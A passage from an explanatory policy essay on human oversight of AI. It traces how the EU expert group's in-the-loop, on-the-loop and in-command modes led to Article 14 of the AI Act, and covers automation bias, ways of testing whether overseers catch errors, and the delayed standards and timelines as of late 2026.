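The guidelines' rule that less oversight calls for more testing is part of an answer to these criticisms. Baum and Laux suggest another part, which is that anticipatory control may still work for agents that are too fast for anyone to supervise step by step. For example, a user could deny an agent access to payment systems before it starts, so that no one has to notice a bad payment in time.

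However, an organisation can also use the group's rule to justify lighter testing, and the EDPS warns against relying on people instead of tests. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. The providers relied on doctors to catch its mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. The rule would be safe only if organisations measured how well their overseers perform, and the guidelines contain no such provision.

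### Did the guidelines have to be general?

Smuha, the group's coordinator, defends the guidelines as a whole and does not discuss the three modes. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so Smuha considers it misplaced, or at least "wrongly addressed", to criticise the group for not making them binding. The members agreed on a framework for all AI systems but did not think one way of implementing it would suit every sector, so they proposed piloting the assessment list. They also regarded the text as a starting point that they could revise.

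Larsson offers a more qualified defence, arguing that soft guidance may have been appropriate because AI was developing quickly and research could not yet provide a firm basis for regulation. But Larsson also calls ethical guidelines "often procedurally weak", and quotes Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the expert group, on the risk that ethics becomes a "fig leaf" with no significant consequences for the technology.

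The guidelines are voluntary, so nobody can enforce them, but that does not excuse unclear definitions. If anything, a voluntary text needs to be clearer than a law, because no court will settle what it means.

The cross-sector argument is better, because it explains why the group did not say how many minutes a caseworker needs or which systems should wait for human approval. But the difference between a system that waits for a person's approval and one that a person can stop is the same for a car, a loan and a benefits claim, and the four conditions that the EDPS adopts are as general as anything in the guidelines. The group could have included both the distinction and the conditions without writing separate rules for each sector.

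The group could not have known about later experiments on how badly people oversee systems, though Bainbridge's paper was already 36 years old when the group wrote the guidelines. The pilot could have provided more evidence, but it did not test how well anyone oversees a system.

Lack of time probably explains this better than principle does. The members had nine months to reach a consensus while also working on a second report. They had wanted to try out the assessment list on a few real uses before releasing it, but the deadline prevented this.

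The group also thought that voluntary guidance was not enough. In its second report, the policy recommendations of June 2019, it urged policymakers to consider binding rules for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, including mandatory traceability, auditability and oversight in advance.

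## What Article 14 of the AI Act kept, changed and left out

In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which contained the binding rules the expert group had asked for. Article 14, on human oversight, keeps several of the guidelines' ideas but not the names of the three modes.

### From the guidelines to the Act

The policy paper with which the Commission welcomed the guidelines in April 2019 repeated the three terms and their definitions. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document on possible AI legislation, which described four forms of oversight instead:

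- A human approves an output before it takes effect. For example, only a human could refuse an application for social security benefits.
- An output takes effect at once, but a human can review it afterwards, as with a refused credit card application.
- A human monitors the system and can step in or switch it off, as with a stop button in a driverless car.
- Designers build in limits, so that the car stops operating when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable.

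This list was clearer than the one in the guidelines. It separates approval in advance from later correction, and whoever monitors a system can also stop it.

The Commission left the list out of its April 2021 proposal for the Act. The proposal instead set out what overseers must be able to do, whatever the arrangement. The European Parliament and the member states' governments kept that approach but changed some details. For instance, overseers now have to "properly" rather than "fully" understand a system.

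None of the three labels appears in the final Act, but recital 27 mentions the guidelines. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles and create no duties of their own. Recital 27 summarises the seven requirements as non-binding principles and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Recital 73, which explains Article 14, does not mention the guidelines, but it refers to helping an overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene", which is close to Muller's "if, when and how". Muller meant society's choice whether to use AI, while the recital is about an operator's decision whether to intervene in a running system.

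### What Article 14 requires

The guidelines covered all AI systems, whereas Article 14 covers only high-risk ones. The hypothetical benefits agency's model would count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess who qualifies for essential benefits.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has five paragraphs. Under the first, providers must design a system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Under the second, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

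The third paragraph requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a software company could build a screen that holds back the benefits agency's refusals and let the agency decide who watches the screen.

The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The fifth adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. A deployer cannot act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the technology's most obvious uses.

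Article 26 also places duties on deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend the use of a system if risks or malfunctions arise, as the German technical association VDE notes. The benefits agency could therefore no longer let wrongful refusals continue for a month while engineers corrected the model.

### How the three modes map onto Article 14

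| Article 14 | Closest idea in the guidelines | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 14(3): oversight in proportion to risk, autonomy and context | The rule that less oversight calls for more testing | The risk now determines the amount of oversight |
| 14(4)(a): understand the system's limits, monitor it and address anomalies | Human-on-the-loop | Overseers must be able to deal with what they find |
| 14(4)(b): remain aware of automation bias | None of the modes | New |
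| 14(4)(c): interpret the output correctly | The separate requirement on transparency | Now part of oversight as well |
| 14(4)(d): decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Human-in-command | The power goes to the assigned overseer |
| 14(4)(e): intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The stop button in the assessment lists | The stop must be safe |
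| 14(5): two people confirm a biometric match | Human-in-the-loop | Approval is compulsory, but only for this use |

Recital 27 and the Commission's explanation of its 2021 proposal both document the general link between the guidelines and the Act. No official text matches individual paragraphs of Article 14 to the modes, so the table's rows are inferences from the wording.

Article 14(4)(d) matches the guidelines most closely, because their definition of human-in-command also includes not using a system "in a particular situation" and overriding its decisions. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), explains 14(4)(d) in almost the same words as that definition in its non-binding guide to Article 14.

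Article 14(3) matches the guidelines less closely. It links oversight to autonomy, which makes it closer to their 2018 draft than to the final version. The guidelines also used testing to make up for missing oversight, whereas Article 14 uses oversight to address risks that remain after other measures. Providers cannot use oversight as a reason to skip testing, because the Act has separate requirements on accuracy and risk management.

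*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which turns the Act's requirements into practical checks, puts manual override, supervisory control and "strategic governance" under one heading, "human in the loop". The guidelines would have classed strategic governance as human-in-command.

### What the Act left out

The guidelines and the White Paper both connected oversight with human autonomy. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that Article 14 does not state autonomy as an aim and mentions only reducing risks. The expert group would have considered it a problem in itself if the agency's caseworkers followed an accurate model so routinely that they no longer decided anything themselves. Under Article 14, this matters only if it creates a risk to someone's health, safety or rights.

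The Act keeps some of the guidelines' concern for human agency outside Article 14. The group had worried about systems that manipulate people, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists harmful manipulation and deception among the nine banned practices. A ban is also the clearest case of society deciding whether to use AI at all, which was Muller's original point. For systems that the Act allows, the deployer makes that decision.

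Human-in-command also covered a system's wider effects on society, but Article 14 does not require anyone to oversee them. At the benefits agency, an overseer would not have to find out whether eligible people had stopped applying, unless this amounted to a risk to their rights. Article 27 requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. This keeps part of the impact assessment in the guidelines, though at a later stage than the group wanted.

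Corrêa and colleagues also criticise how the Act divides work between provider and deployer. The provider chooses the oversight measures, which are mostly technical, but may not know where and how the deployer will use the system. The Act does not require them to work together before the first use, although providers must later collect information on how their systems perform. The company that sells the agency its model might therefore design a careful review screen without knowing that only two caseworkers will be available to use it.

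### Whether Article 14 is clearer than the guidelines

The Act fixes the worst gap in the guidelines' definition of human-on-the-loop by requiring that overseers be able to intervene in a running system. It also makes clear that the deployer chooses and trains the overseers. Providers that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller companies). But Article 14 does not define "effectively", and it has no criteria for when an overseer should step in, which was Koulu's main complaint about the earlier documents.

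*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers one way to define "effectively". The EDPS later adopted the paper's four conditions, which it calls causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, is broader than the authority to disagree with a machine. Someone who watches a fleet of driverless cars may have full authority but find the job so dull that their attention inevitably drifts.

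Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. This suggests testing for Elish's moral crumple zone by checking whether the person blamed met those conditions. If the agency blames a caseworker who had no time to read the file, it is blaming someone who did not meet them.

The Act meets the first two of the four conditions quite well, since overseers must be able to override or stop a system and to understand its limits and output. It partly supports self-control by requiring that overseers be made aware of automation bias and that deployers give them authority and support. Article 14 does not mention intentions. A deployer could give its staff training and a stop button and then set targets that discourage them from using it, as happened in the Robodebt scheme. An authority might argue that such staff lack the "necessary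 support", but the Act does not spell this out.

### Gate or switch

Baum and Laux see oversight under Article 14 as a form of human-on-the-loop, with the overseer acting as a switch. They think this may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, where the only test, as worded, is whether a human took part in the decision. A caseworker who signs every refusal without reading it passes that test, but a colleague who studies the pattern of refusals and can halt them may do far more for claimants.

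The rule on biometric matches does not fit this reading well, because the two people who confirm a match are gates in Baum and Laux's sense. AESIA also gives nearly the opposite advice. It usually recommends human-in-the-loop for high-risk systems and advises against human-on-the-loop, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In its two examples, a doctor approves each insulin pump dose and an official approves each financial aid award.

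This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "on the loop". AESIA uses the term for people who can reverse an action only after it has happened, whereas Baum and Laux also use it for people who can stop the action beforehand. Giving a caseworker one week to veto a refusal before it takes effect would largely meet AESIA's objection.

AESIA still differs from Baum and Laux in relying on the doctor's approval as the safeguard. Baum and Laux accept that the same person may have to approve decisions and oversee the system, but warn that this makes it harder to keep a critical distance. They suggest adding an independent person to review overall patterns. Having both is probably sensible for the benefits agency, since a caseworker can notice an odd claim and an independent reviewer can notice a pattern of decisions against self-employed people.

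Complying with Article 14 does not necessarily satisfy the GDPR. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have made the responsible person aware of automation bias. They base this on the SCHUFA judgment about reliance on credit scores.

### Automation bias as a legal duty

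Article 14 names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. The reference was already in the 2021 proposal, but the drafting history contains no explanation of why the Act singles out this bias. The fullest discussion they found is in an opinion of the European Parliament, which warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgment. The opinion also noted, much as the expert group had, that a human in the loop is "not feasible in all cases" as a corrective.

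Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that many of its causes are beyond the provider's control. A provider can change the interface and the instructions, but the deployer decides the workload, training and working environment. They argue that deployers should share the duty because Article 26 already requires them to appoint competent overseers and support them well, although it does not mention the bias.

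A provider might also treat the duty as a requirement to display a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 calls for *effective* oversight, so the measures have to work. The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports their view, because the warning it tested was ineffective. The experiment also found algorithm aversion, which the Act does not mention. A provider anxious to comply could design a system to present its advice as so uncertain that overseers reject it even when it is good, which would harm the deployer and the people affected.

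Enforcing the duty will be hard. One bad decision rarely proves a bias, so a court would probably rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records. A log showing that a caseworker approved each refusal within five seconds would be fairly strong evidence.

Often nobody can be certain what the unbiased decision would have been. Suppose a hiring system considers ten men and ten women and selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's 80% minimum for fairness. An overseer might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such statistics. If the overseer lets the result stand, it is hard to prove that automation bias was the reason.

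Laux and Ruschemeier also identify a gap in the Act's scope. A provider can exempt a system from the high-risk rules if, for example, the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. The provider makes this judgment itself, and no authority checks it beforehand. Automation bias may still lead people to follow an exempted system, and Article 14 would not apply to it.

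Under the Commission's draft guidance on classification, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A company therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by having a human in the loop.

### Testing whether oversight works

An auditor could check compliance with a list, asking whether there is a stop button and whether the overseers have had training. This costs little, but an organisation could pass even if its overseers miss most errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes an alternative, which is to observe overseers at work and measure whether they notice and correct bad outputs. Such studies need time and specialist skills, their results may not apply to another workplace, and an organisation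 may have to repeat them when the system or the staff change.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a study when the checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, since an organisation can always argue afterwards that its method was the best available. Small companies without a compliance department would suffer most from the uncertainty.

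AESIA proposes a fairly simple test, a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce wrong outputs. It would run only in a test environment, so that no real patient or applicant is harmed. The benefits agency could plant 40 wrongful refusals among 400 test claims and count how many its caseworkers catch. If they caught 24, they would have missed 40% of the errors, a rate the agency could not learn from a checklist. People probably pay more attention in a test than in their normal work, so the real miss rate could well be higher.

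### The position in December 2026

Article 14 does not yet apply. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists the new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

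The law presumes that a system built to harmonised standards meets the requirements those standards cover. The Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published it in August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for public comment until 7 October. The draft's main categories are retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring, so it sorts oversight by when people act, as Baum and Laux do, rather than by the guidelines' three modes. It also has a section on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, which the expert group gave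 no guidance on. Another section covers testing for automation bias. If the final version keeps it, providers will find it harder to treat awareness of this bias as a matter of displaying a warning.

The European Commission has published less on oversight itself. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk, but leave the requirements for such systems to later guidelines. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

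Until a court rules on the matter, standards bodies will determine much of what "effective" oversight means in practice. How these bodies work is in dispute. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how they develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).
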